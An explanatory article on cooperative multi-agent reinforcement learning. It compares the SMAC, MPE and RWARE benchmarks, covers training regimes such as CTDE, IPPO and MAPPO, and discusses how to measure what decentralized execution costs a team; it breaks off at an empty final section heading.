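# Fairness of Benchmark Comparisons in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: SMAC, MPE and RWARE

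## Background: teams of learning agents and who knows what

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains several agents, such as warehouse robots, search drones or units in a video game, to act as a team. The setting is cooperative because the whole team receives a single reward. Researchers compare training methods mostly on simulated testbeds, which are families of tasks with fixed rules and scoring. Three of these are the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which stages small battles in a strategy game, the Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE), where simple bodies move about a plane, and the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), where robots fetch shelves. The methods differ mainly in how much information the agents share and at what stage they share it.

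In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial. It observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy, the rule for picking actions, is usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each available action. Nobody shows the agent the correct action. Instead, it attempts the task many times, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely. Each attempt is called an episode, and the total reward is called the return. Later rewards often count for slightly less, because the algorithm multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

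Learning is harder in a team because a shared reward does not show which agent earned it, and because each agent's surroundings include other agents whose behaviour changes as they learn.

### The Dec-POMDP

The standard formal model of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Two warehouse robots serve to illustrate it. In the simulation that Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, released to other researchers, robots must find requested shelves, carry them to a workstation and put them back. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists the parts of the model, and each has a counterpart in the warehouse:

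- A finite set of agents: here, the two robots.
- A set of states, with a probability for each possible starting state. A state describes the simulated world completely: where both robots stand and which way they face, where every shelf is, which shelves are on request. This is the global state, and neither robot sees it.
- A set of actions for each agent. A robot can drive forward, turn left or right, and load or unload a shelf. Both robots choose at the same moment, and the pair of choices is the joint action.
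- A transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action. It needs both choices, because whether one robot gets down an aisle may depend on whether the other has just driven into it.
- A reward function, which assigns one number to a state and a joint action. Both robots receive that number, whichever of them delivered the shelf.
- A set of possible observations for each agent, and an observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action. A robot observes only the block of three by three cells around it.
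- A horizon, meaning the number of steps in an episode, or a discount factor. Most work uses one or the other.

A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent. Each local policy maps that agent's own history of actions and observations to its next action. The model is called "decentralized" because robot 1 cannot base its move on something that only robot 2 has seen. This restriction applies only to acting, so an engineer may work out both policies together beforehand, with complete knowledge of the warehouse. Only the training algorithm uses the reward, which is not an input to the policies. Amato distinguishes the agent from the algorithm because the two may have access to very different information.

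Solving a Dec-POMDP exactly means finding the joint policy with the highest expected return. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; proof from 2000) showed that this problem is NEXP-complete with a finite horizon for any fixed number of agents from two upwards. This means no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. The problem is polynomial for a single agent that sees the full state, and PSPACE-complete for a single agent with partial observations, where exact methods need exponential time.

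The number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose two robots each have two actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, each robot can encounter 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories and needs an action for each, which makes 2^7 = 128 possible policies per robot and 16,384 pairs. Over five steps, there are 31 histories, more than two billion policies per robot, and about 4.6 × 10^18 pairs.

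In their proof, Bernstein and colleagues construct a game in which chance privately assigns each of two agents a square on an enormous board. Each agent must then name a tile for its own square. The pair avoids a penalty only if the tiles are identical when the squares are the same and compatible when the squares are neighbours. The problem is hard because neither agent knows the other's square. To be sure of avoiding the penalty, the agents must agree in advance on a valid tiling of the whole board, and deciding whether such a tiling exists is NEXP-complete.

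That result describes the worst case, and the problems particular teams face can be much easier to solve. If every agent sees the full state, single-agent methods can find a joint solution, and each agent carries out its own part. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) proves that an intermediate case is NP-complete, in which the agents' observations together determine the state and no agent's actions affect another agent's part of the world or what that agent observes of it. So knowing that a scenario is a Dec-POMDP helps very little in judging how much its hidden information matters.

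### Three regimes

Training and acting are separate phases, and agents can use local or shared information in each. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) classifies methods into three regimes based on these two choices.

Under independent learning, training and execution are both local. The algorithm that trains robot 1 receives only robot 1's observations and actions and the team reward. Any single-agent method can be used, and independent learning is the only option if the robots have to learn while deployed, without a joint training phase. In experiments, the agents are rarely fully independent. Amato points out that these methods usually assume that all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same episodes.

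In centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE), the robots train in a laboratory or a simulator, where the algorithm can use both robots' histories and the global state. After training, each robot acts only on its own history. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, describes CTDE as the dominant model in current research. The survey identifies its dependence on central infrastructure during training as a drawback, because privacy rules or a fully distributed setting may rule out such infrastructure.

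Central control, also known as centralized training with centralized execution (CTCE), pools information during both training and execution. One controller receives both robots' observations at every step and picks the joint action. This assumes fast, free and perfect communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. The controller can carry out any joint policy that the separate robots could, so its best achievable return is at least as high as theirs. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, worked this way, with one agent directing all the units.

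| Regime | What the algorithm can use in training | What an agent's action can depend on | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | One agent's observations and actions, and the team reward | Its own history | IQL, IPPO |
| CTDE | All agents' observations and actions, and the global state | Its own history | VDN, QMIX, MAPPO |
| Central control | All agents' observations and actions | All agents' histories | One controller for the team |

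"Decentralized" can therefore refer to either phase, and papers that don't specify which cause a good deal of confusion. An independent learner is decentralized in both training and execution, while a CTDE method is decentralized only in execution. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that decentralized policies need not come from decentralized learning. Labels in the literature are not always reliable either. Amato gives the example of the Multi-Agent Transformer, which many papers file under CTDE even though it needs central control to run, because each agent's action depends on the other agents' observations and on the actions already chosen by earlier agents in the sequence. Other papers use "fully decentralized" for agents that exchange messages during both training and execution.

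### Five methods

Most comparisons on the testbeds involve some of five methods, and these build on two older ideas from single-agent learning.

The first is to learn values. A Q-value, Q(h, a), estimates the return from taking action *a* after history *h* and acting well from then on, and the policy is simply to take the action with the highest value. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate a little way (the learning rate α) towards the reward *r* just received plus the best value available at the next history *h′*:

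Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ]

Actor-critic methods instead train two networks, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the expected return from the current situation. The algorithm makes an action more likely when the return is better than the critic's estimate. The critic is needed only during training, so it can take inputs that the agent will not have when it acts.

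Methods also differ in which experience they can learn from. Off-policy methods can learn from episodes from older versions of the policy. They store these in a replay buffer and reuse them, which extracts more learning from each simulated step. On-policy methods use fresh episodes from the current policy and then discard them. In a team, replay can mislead an agent, because old episodes show how its teammates used to behave. Amato recounts that early work on independent learners got better results with the buffer switched off, because each agent was drawing different episodes.

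In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent learns its own Q-values over its own history and treats the other agents as part of the environment. That environment changes as the other agents learn, so IQL may never converge. Even with correct values, the agents can fail to coordinate. For example, two robots that meet head-on can pass each other if both keep right or both keep left. Each robot values left and right equally, so it cannot tell from its own values which side the other will choose.

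Value decomposition networks (VDN) keep separate action values for each agent but train them together. The algorithm fits the sum of these values to the team's return, so that Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ). Each agent needs only its own term to choose an action.

QMIX replaces VDN's sum with a small mixing network whose weights depend on the global state and cannot be negative. Raising one agent's value can therefore never lower the team's value, so the agents' individually best actions together form the best joint action. The method fails when an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment, because a mixing network with this constraint cannot represent the true team value. VDN has the same weakness because it is a special case of QMIX.

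Independent PPO (IPPO) applies proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy actor-critic method, to each agent separately, with a critic that receives only local observations. PPO limits how much a policy changes in one update by clipping the ratio between an action's new and old probability. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues clip it to between 0.8 and 1.2.

Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) has the same actor and clipping, but its critic receives the global state, or all agents' observations joined together where a testbed supplies no state. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) defines the two methods by this difference in the critic's input.

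### Memory and shared networks

Two design choices apply to all five methods, and one is memory. A feed-forward policy responds only to the current observation, while a recurrent policy carries an internal state from step to step that summarizes the agent's history. A robot that passed a requested shelf two steps ago, and can no longer see it in its three-by-three window, needs such a summary to turn back for it. Amato notes that policies without memory can be arbitrarily worse than policies with it, but that they do well when a task is not really partially observable or when the past does not help. Some implementations take an intermediate approach, such as that of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, who feed their networks the last few observations.

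The other is parameter sharing, in which all agents use one neural network instead of one each. The network learns from all the agents' experience at once, and it usually receives the agent's identity as an extra input so that two agents in the same situation can behave differently. Yu and colleagues share parameters wherever the agents have identical observation and action spaces, and report that this makes learning more efficient. But Papoudakis and colleagues, who train their methods both with and without sharing, cite earlier evidence that a shared network can become a bottleneck when the agents are of different types.

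Parameter sharing also makes the regimes harder to separate. Amato counts any method with shared parameters as CTDE, including IPPO, because robots that learn separately in separate warehouses have no common network to update. Papoudakis and colleagues list IPPO as a method without centralized training. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues treat it as independent learning but acknowledge that it uses centralized training in one respect, by sharing parameters. On either classification, the usual comparison between IPPO and MAPPO is between two methods that both involve sharing, with MAPPO sharing more.

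Suppose QMIX delivers more shelves than IPPO in a warehouse scenario. The gap could come from QMIX's access to the global state in training, its replay buffer, or the fact that it learns values while IPPO learns a policy directly. Comparing IPPO with MAPPO is cleaner, but a tie could mean either that shared information is useless in general or that the scenario had no hidden information worth sharing. And because all five methods act on local observations, ranking them cannot measure what a team loses without central control. When one regime outscores another on a testbed, how much of the result is about decentralization, and how much is specific to the testbed?

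## What SMAC, MPE and RWARE contain and what they score

A reader can't tell how much of a result comes from decentralization and how much from the testbed without knowing what an agent sees, which actions it can take, when the team earns a reward and which number researchers report. SMAC, MPE and RWARE differ on all of these, partly because three groups built them for different reasons.

### SMAC

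By 2019, researchers working on single agents had shared tests, such as a standard collection of Atari games. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) saw nothing comparable for cooperative teams. Most papers used one-off toy problems, which could be too simple or tuned to the method under test. They built SMAC on StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies. SMAC includes only the fighting, which players call micromanagement because it involves fine control of individual units.

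In an ordinary game of StarCraft, one player commands the whole army. SMAC gives each unit its own agent, which sees only a circle around that unit. Samvelyan and colleagues added this restriction to the game to create decentralized problems, and they acknowledge that their agents are far more restricted than a normal player.

An agent sees to a distance of nine. For every living ally and enemy within that range, it receives the distance, relative position, health, unit type and shield (a second layer of protection that some units have, which regenerates when they are not being hit). It also receives the last action of each visible ally, and the height and walkability of eight points around it. It cannot distinguish a teammate out of range from a dead one. The global state covers every unit on the map and includes two features missing from the observations, the energy of Medivacs (healing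 units) and the cooldown of the other allied units (the time until each can attack again).

Living agents can move in four directions, stop, or attack one particular enemy, and dead agents can only pass. Medivacs heal a chosen ally instead of attacking. Each agent has six basic actions plus one per enemy, so the total ranges from 7 in the scenario with one enemy to 70 in the scenario with 64.

An agent can attack only enemies within a distance of six. The simulator enforces this with an action mask, which marks the actions each agent can take at each step. Agents see further than they can shoot, so they could work out everything in the mask from their observations, but the mask saves them from having to learn the rule. Even a policy that ignored its observation could tell from the mask which enemies were in range.

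SMAC gives every unit the same sight range and the same shooting range, whatever its reach in the original game. The shooting range is shorter than the sight range, which forces agents to move before they can fire. Zealots, which fight hand to hand, can be ordered to attack well before they are close enough to land a blow.

StarCraft's built-in scripted AI commands the enemy army and orders its units to attack at the start of every episode. Normally, an idle StarCraft unit that comes under fire shoots back without orders. Samvelyan and colleagues switched this reflex off for the learning team and left it on for the enemy, so the team fights only if its agents choose to.

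#### Rewards and win rates

A SMAC episode ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat. By default, the team receives a dense reward for damage dealt and for each kill, plus a bonus for victory. A sparse option gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on all other steps.

Much of what teams achieve on SMAC depends on the dense reward setting. In *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020) tried sparse rewards in a battle between two groups of three Marines, a very simple scenario by SMAC's standards. None of the six methods they ran, including QMIX, learned to win. Their own method ended with a return close to zero because its agents had learned to run away, which avoided the −1 reward for losing.

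The standard score in SMAC is the win rate. Samvelyan and colleagues pause training every 10,000 steps and play 32 test battles with random exploration switched off. They repeat the training run five times and report the median and interquartile range. With 32 battles, one win or loss changes a run's score by about three percentage points, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

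Papoudakis and colleagues report returns as their main SMAC measure because the algorithms maximize return. They warn that higher returns do not always come with higher win rates. Under the dense reward, a team that does heavy damage in every battle but loses them all can earn as much as a team that wins some battles and loses badly in others.

SMAC also has rules for fair comparison. Researchers may not change the maps, the time limits or the opponent's difficulty. The rules allow CTDE, including exchanging network parameters and gradients during training, but exclude central control. Results that follow the protocol therefore don't measure how well the same army could do with pooled information.

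#### The fourteen scenarios

SMAC has 14 scenarios, and most of their names list the units. In 5m_vs_6m, five Marines fight six. In 3s5z, each side has three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and five Zealots. Each scenario fixes the number, type and starting position of the units, a choice that its successor, SMACv2, reversed.

In four scenarios the two armies are identical. These symmetric battles are hardest when some units are especially effective against others, because the agents have to discover this and protect vulnerable teammates. Five more scenarios are asymmetric because the enemy has the same kinds of units but more of them. In these, the agents need to concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, without firing more shots than it takes to kill it.

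In the other five, the two sides have different kinds of units, and some of these battles depend on a particular tactic. Three Stalkers can beat five Zealots only by kiting, which means retreating out of reach as the enemy gives chase and shooting between retreats. Samvelyan and colleagues found that this takes at least 100 steps, so the reward for good play arrives late. In the corridor scenario, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings and must block a narrow passage so that the Zerglings cannot surround them.

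Teams range from 2 to 27 agents. Twelve of the 14 scenarios have ten agents or fewer, and the other two are bane_vs_bane with 24 and 27m_vs_30m with 27. Each agent in 27m_vs_30m has 36 actions, so there are about 10^42 joint actions.

Samvelyan and colleagues sorted the scenarios into Easy, Hard and Super Hard by how well the methods of 2019 performed on them, so the labels depend on those methods as much as on the battles. They also tested a hand-written rule that has the whole team attack the nearest enemy until it dies, then the next nearest. The rule did relatively poorly even though it ignores the limit on sight and so uses more information than the agents have. This is good evidence that the battles require more than concentrated fire, but it doesn't show whether an agent would gain from knowing what a distant teammate can see.

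### MPE

Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel built the first version of the Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE) to study how groups of agents develop a language. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, then adapted it to test MADDPG, an actor-critic method whose critics receive every agent's observations and actions during training. They wanted a mix of cooperation, competition and communication, so MPE is a collection of small, different games. Many later papers have used it as a general benchmark.

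The plane contains fixed landmarks as well as the moving bodies. Positions are continuous and time advances in steps. Observations are short lists of relative positions, sometimes with velocities. In the version that Papoudakis and colleagues use, an episode lasts 25 steps, a mobile agent can stay put or move in one of four directions, and the team receives a reward at every step.

Five scenarios turn up most often.

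**Spread**, which Lowe and colleagues call cooperative navigation, asks three agents to cover three landmarks without bumping into each other. With x_i for the position of agent *i* and y_l for the position of landmark *l*, the reward at each step is

r = − Σ_l min_i ‖x_i − y_l‖ − (a penalty for collisions)

so each landmark costs the team the distance to whichever agent is nearest. Every agent observes its own position and velocity and the relative positions of all the other agents and landmarks. Papoudakis and colleagues class the scenario as fully observable. Strictly speaking, the list omits teammates' velocities, but an agent with memory can recover them by comparing two successive positions. The remaining difficulty is deciding who goes where. There are six ways to assign three agents to three landmarks, and agents that see the same positions and apply the same rule, such as the shortest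 total distance, will settle on the same assignment without exchanging anything.

In **Speaker-Listener**, two agents must communicate to do well. The speaker cannot move and sees only the colour of the target landmark. The listener sees where the three landmarks are but not which one is the target. At each step the speaker sends one of three messages, and both agents lose reward in proportion to the listener's distance from the target. The messages have no preset meaning, so the agents have to develop a code. Lowe and colleagues found that when agents were trained with standard single-agent methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks.

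**Reference** makes this two-way. Both agents move and both send messages, and each knows only the landmark that the other has to reach.

**Adversary** and **Predator-Prey** are competitive games that researchers have to convert before a cooperative method can use them. In Adversary, two teammates know which of two landmarks is the goal, and a third agent, the adversary, has to guess it from their behaviour. The team's reward is higher when one of its members is close to the goal and the adversary is far from it, so the best plan is to cover both landmarks without revealing which one is the goal. In Predator-Prey, three slow predators chase a faster prey around two obstacles and share a reward whenever one of them touches it. Agents in both scenarios see all relative positions.

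To make the two games cooperative, Papoudakis and colleagues first trained all the agents, including the opponents, with MADDPG for 25,000 episodes. They then froze the adversary and the prey, making them part of the environment, and trained new teams against them. A team's score therefore depends on how good the frozen opponent is, so a laboratory that trains its own prey is in effect using a different scenario with the same name.

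The reported score is the return, which is hard to interpret on its own. In Spread, the nine methods that Papoudakis and colleagues compared had returns between about −204 and −127. Zero is out of reach because the agents start away from the landmarks, and nobody reports the best possible value alongside the scores. To average across scenarios, Papoudakis and colleagues rescale the returns in each one so that the worst result any method obtained becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. A 1 therefore means only that no other tested method did better.

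### RWARE

Christianos and colleagues introduced RWARE for a study of exploration, which means finding out which actions lead to any reward. Papoudakis and colleagues, from the same laboratory, explain that multi-agent research had far fewer hard exploration tests than single-agent research.

The warehouse is a grid with workstations along the bottom edge. It comes in four preset sizes, from tiny (10 by 11 cells) to large (16 by 29). A fixed number of shelves is requested at any time, and as soon as a robot delivers one, the simulator requests another at random. By default there are as many requests as robots. An easy setting doubles that number, and a hard setting halves it, which makes a robot less likely to find a requested shelf by chance.

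Each robot receives 71 numbers. Eight give its coordinates, whether it is carrying a shelf, which way it faces, and whether it stands on a path where it may not put a shelf down. The other 63 describe its three-by-three view, with seven numbers per cell for whether there is a robot, which way that robot faces, whether there is a shelf, and whether the shelf is requested. A robot therefore sees that a shelf is requested only when the shelf is within one cell of it. Robots cannot send messages.

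An empty robot can drive under the shelves, but a loaded one has to keep to the aisles. The aisles are narrow, so two loaded robots that meet head-on block each other. Papoudakis and colleagues observed that two robots rarely get stuck, while teams of four need a good deal of coordination to avoid jams.

#### One delivery, step by step

Suppose an empty robot is facing up an aisle. A requested shelf stands four cells ahead and one cell to the left, and the workstation is in the same aisle, four cells behind the robot. The robot cannot see the shelf yet. The quickest delivery takes 19 actions:

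1. Drive forward four times to draw level with the shelf. The shelf comes into view after the third move.
2. Turn left and drive forward once, ending up underneath it (6 actions so far).
3. Load the shelf (7).
4. Turn twice, because each turn covers only 90 degrees, and drive forward into the aisle (10).
5. Turn right to face down the aisle and drive forward eight times to the workstation (19).

The robot receives the reward of 1 on its nineteenth action and nothing for the first eighteen. It is still carrying the shelf and cannot pick up another until it has put this one back. Returning the shelf to the same spot takes 13 more actions, which also earn no reward: two turns, eight moves, another turn, one move and the unloading.

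A robot that picks among its four actions at random has about a one in 275 billion chance of producing that exact sequence from that position. The real odds of an accidental delivery are much better, because other routes also work and an episode has 500 steps. They are still low enough that a learning algorithm may go a long time without receiving a reward, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from.

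The RWARE score is the number of deliveries the team makes in an episode. In the tiny warehouse with four robots, the best method that Christianos and colleagues tested averaged about 45, so each robot made roughly 11 deliveries, or one every 44 steps. Unlike an MPE return, this number has an obvious practical meaning, but its maximum is also unknown.

### The testbeds side by side

| Testbed or scenario | What an agent sees | Reward | Learning agents | Communication |
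|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | Partial: units within a distance of nine | Dense by default, sparse as an option | 2 to 27 | No messages; last actions of visible allies |
| MPE Spread | Full | Dense | 3 | None |
| MPE Speaker-Listener | Partial: only the speaker knows the target | Dense | 2 | One-way messages |
| MPE Reference | Partial: each agent knows only the other's target | Dense | 2 | Two-way messages |
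| MPE Adversary | Full | Dense | 2, against a pretrained adversary | None |
| MPE Predator-Prey | Full | Dense | 3, against a pretrained prey | None |
| RWARE | Partial: three-by-three block of cells | Sparse | 2 to 4 in most comparisons | None |

Team sizes in published comparisons are often smaller than the testbeds allow. Papoudakis and colleagues list 2 to 10 agents for SMAC because they chose five scenarios in that range. RWARE has ready-made settings for up to 20 robots, but they ran it with two and four.

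The testbeds also differ in several properties at once, so it is risky to explain a result by any single one. RWARE hides more information than Spread does and also gives rewards far less often. In the experiments of Papoudakis and colleagues, IQL, VDN and QMIX averaged less than one delivery per episode in every RWARE scenario, while IPPO and MAPPO averaged about 20 or more. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute the value-based methods' low scores to the sparse reward. That is a better explanation than hidden information, because the same three methods do well in several SMAC scenarios, where information is also hidden.

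### Same name, different rules

Several of these scenarios exist in more than one version, mainly for speed. Papoudakis and colleagues timed 10,000 steps of random play on a laptop processor. MPE's Speaker-Listener took under a second, RWARE took four to eight seconds, and SMAC, which runs the StarCraft II engine, took 8 to 25 seconds. At the rate they measured for SMAC's 3s5z scenario, the 40 million steps they used to train PPO-type methods would take about 21 hours on a single processor thread, not counting the time spent on learning.

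Newer versions use JAX, a programming library that can run thousands of copies of a simulation at once on a graphics chip. SMAX, the JAX counterpart of SMAC, does not use StarCraft. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a simplified battle simulator with its own rule-based opponent. The team earns +1 for a win, with optional extra rewards for damage and kills, and an episode stops after 100 steps.

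SMAX's 100-step limit matters for 3s_vs_5z, which also exists in SMAC, where the Stalkers have to kite for at least 100 steps to win. Either a step in SMAX covers more of the battle or the Stalkers can win faster there, so the two versions are different tasks.

The type of score also differs. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (Daniel, de Kock and colleagues, 2024) reports SMAX results as returns, with a maximum of 2. MAPPO's return of 1.07 on 5m_vs_6m cannot be converted to a win rate without knowing how much of it came from damage. On 6h_vs_8z, MAPPO scored 1.99, close to perfect, although Samvelyan and colleagues had rated that scenario Super Hard and 5m_vs_6m only Hard. Better algorithms and longer training since 2019 may explain part of this reversal, but they would have to have helped far more on 6h_vs_8z than on 5m_vs_6m, so the change of simulator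 is a likely cause too. Readers can easily miss that change because Daniel and colleagues introduce SMAX under the name of the original challenge.

The JAX version of RWARE changes the collision rule. In the original, when two robots try to enter the same cell, the simulator lets one through and the other loses a step. In the JAX version, a collision ends the episode, as Hidaoui and colleagues point out. After a collision at step 100, the team loses all the deliveries it could have made in the remaining 400 steps. The best policy is therefore more cautious, and knowing where teammates are matters more. The effect should grow with team size, and Hidaoui and colleagues run the warehouse with as many as 32 robots.

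RWARE's reward also comes in two versions. Christianos and colleagues rewarded only the robot that made the delivery. *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, an overview of testbeds from the same group, calls such a task "collaborative" because the robots' goals are aligned but their rewards are not identical, and reserves "cooperative" for tasks with one shared reward. With individual rewards, the original warehouse is not a Dec-POMDP. Papoudakis and colleagues made it a Dec-POMDP by giving all robots the same reward, which also makes learning harder. Christianos and colleagues had to make the same change to run QMIX, which assumes a shared reward, but the independent learners in their main comparison kept individual rewards. In the easiest warehouse, they also tested independent learners on the shared reward, and these still learned. They did not report this test for the harder warehouses,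 where rewards are rarer.

MPE has no single authoritative version either. Lowe and colleagues trained policies with continuous actions, whereas Papoudakis and colleagues used five discrete movements. Predator-Prey varies the most. In Christianos and colleagues' version, the prey moves slowly, and the team earns a reward only when at least two predators are next to it at the same time. In Papoudakis and colleagues' version, the prey is faster than the predators, and a single predator can score.

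## What "the value of decentralization" means

"The value of decentralization" can mean any of three quantities: the return a team loses because its members act on their own observations, the return it gains by sharing information during training, or the resources saved by running separate agents instead of a central controller. Win rates and returns can be evidence of the return lost or gained, but they usually don't measure the resources saved.

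### Three quantities

The loss from decentralized execution is the best return under central control minus the best return when each agent acts on its own observations. If the best possible central controller of two warehouse robots would average 30 deliveries per episode, and the best possible pair of separate policies would average 26, the loss is 4 deliveries per episode. The loss is never negative, and it depends on the warehouse and its rules, not on how the robots are trained.

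The benefit of centralized training is the return of a team trained with shared information, such as a critic that receives the global state, minus the return of a team trained independently, when both teams act on local observations. It depends on the algorithms and on how long they run. It can be negative, because a critic that receives everyone's observations can make the policy updates noisier, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) notes. Neither team can exceed the best decentralized return, so the benefit is at most the difference between that return and the independent team's. It does not show how much more a central controller could achieve.

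Separate agents also have practical advantages in bandwidth, delay, robustness to failure and computation. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* studies teams that are penalized for the messages they send. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, point out that a Dec-POMDP can include such a penalty, and that a team without communication is the special case in which it is infinite. Central control with instant, unpenalized messages is the opposite extreme. Real fleets of robots fall in between, since radio messages use bandwidth, arrive late and sometimes get lost. An engineer might reasonably accept slightly fewer deliveries from robots that keep working when the network goes down.

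Computation is a burden for a central controller that compares every joint action, because four warehouse robots have 256 joint actions at each step and ten have more than a million. *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bollig and colleagues, 2025) describes a central controller that instead chooses each agent's action separately from pooled observations. With the same number and width of layers, it has at most twice as many parameters as the decentralized policy it replaces. This removes most of the computational objection to central control, but the objection that it requires communication still fully applies.

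### How the best returns are ordered

How well a team can possibly do depends on what its members know when they act. Oliehoek and colleagues prove an ordering for four levels of knowledge:

Q* ≤ Q_BG ≤ Q_POMDP ≤ Q_MDP

Each Q is the expected return from taking a joint action after a given history and then acting as well as that level of knowledge allows.

- **Q\***: each agent knows only its own past actions and observations. This is the ordinary Dec-POMDP.
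- **Q_BG**: each agent also learns what all its teammates saw and did, one step late. (BG stands for Bayesian game, a game in which each player has private information.)
- **Q_POMDP**: one controller receives all the agents' observations at once. This is central control.
- **Q_MDP**: one controller sees the global state.

At the start of an episode nobody has observed anything yet, so the same ordering holds for the best return over the whole episode. Intuitively, extra or earlier knowledge cannot hurt a team that plays optimally. Agents that receive their teammates' observations immediately could wait a step before using them, and a controller that sees the state could generate the observations itself.

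A small invented problem in the same paper illustrates the size of the effect. Two agents make an opening move, each receives one of two private signals, and then they move again. If they pool their signals, they can pick the best joint action for each of the four equally likely combinations. These actions are worth 2.0, 4.0, 4.4 and 2.0, so the opening move is worth their average, 3.1. If each agent acts only on its own signal, it has to choose the same action whatever its teammate received. The best pair of rules then gets 2.0, 3.6, 4.4 and 1.0, an average of 2.75, which is 0.35 lower than with pooled signals.

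The loss from decentralized execution is the gap between Q* and Q_POMDP, not the gap between Q* and Q_MDP. Oliehoek and colleagues stress that agents who share all their observations may still not know the true state. In the decentralized tiger problem, two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Each agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Even if both hear it on the left, there is a 3% chance that it is on the right. Part of the gap between a decentralized team and a controller that sees the global state therefore comes from information that no team member has. SMAC's global state includes enemies that no agent can see, so a comparison with such a controller would overstate the loss from decentralization.

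When every agent sees the full state, all four values are equal and decentralization loses no value, because each agent can carry out its own part of the best joint policy as long as they all break ties in the same way. MPE's Spread is fully observable in its usual form, so decentralized execution cannot explain why one method outscores another there. Decentralization also loses no value if what teammates know makes no difference to an agent's best action.

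Under partial observability, a central controller has many more policies to choose from than separate robots do. Two robots with two actions and two observations each, acting over three steps, have 16,384 possible pairs of separate policies. A central controller can encounter 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 joint histories and has four joint actions for each, which makes 4^21, or about 4.4 trillion policies. Separate robots can carry out almost none of these, because in the rest one robot's action depends on what the other saw. Whether any of the rest is better than the best separate pair depends on the task.

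### What is possible and what training finds

The ordering applies to the best possible policies, and nobody knows what those are for most SMAC or RWARE scenarios. Researchers compare the returns of trained policies, which fall short of the best by unknown amounts. Write V for a best possible return and J for the return that training reached. Then

J_central − J_separate = (V_central − V_separate) + (V_separate − J_separate) − (V_central − J_central)

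The first bracket on the right is the loss from decentralized execution. The other two are training shortfalls, one for the central controller and one for the separate policies. Suppose the best possible controller would make 60 deliveries and the best separate policies 50, but both trained teams make 45. The scores tie even though decentralized execution loses 10 deliveries, because training left the controller 15 short of its best and the separate policies only 5 short. A trained decentralized team can even beat a trained central controller, although the ordering rules this out for the best policies.

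A gap in the other direction can also come entirely from training. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and observe nothing. Both get 11 if they choose the best pair of actions, but −30 if only one of them departs from it. A safer pair gives 7. A central controller has no information that the agents lack, and two separate agents can earn the maximum of 275 over 25 rounds by always playing their parts of the best pair, so decentralized execution loses nothing. The two methods that learned a single policy over joint actions consistently reached 275. A method with separate policies and a central critic usually settled on the safer pair and earned 175, as did a method whose agents share all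 their information but choose their actions independently. These two methods usually fell 100 points short because training did not find the best policy, which their agents could have carried out.

Bhustali and colleagues also measured decentralization against a near-optimal reference, which is rare. Their task is to inspect and repair a system with four components, each looked after by one agent. They define the price of decentralization as

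Δ = (C_dec − C*) / C* × 100%

where C_dec is the expected cost of upkeep under the learned policies and C* is the cost under the best central policy, which they approximated with a planning algorithm that uses the exact model of the system. The average price was 0.3% when the system needed all four components and 10.3% when any one was enough. Redundancy makes the agents' decisions depend on each other: if one component is in good repair, there is little point in paying to maintain the rest.

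Bhustali and colleagues acknowledge that this price can include errors in learning as well as the limits on information, and their results show that it does, so it overstates the loss from decentralized execution. For the most redundant system, the best policy they found came from a method with separate policies and cost 6.3% more than the reference. The best possible separate policies must do at least as well, so the loss from decentralized execution in that system is at most about 6.3%, and the rest of the 10.3% average is a shortfall in training. The learned policies also beat the best rule-of-thumb maintenance schedule, so a study without the near-optimal reference would have found no loss. That reference is available only for small problems, and the planning algorithm could handle at most four components.

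### A ring of private bits

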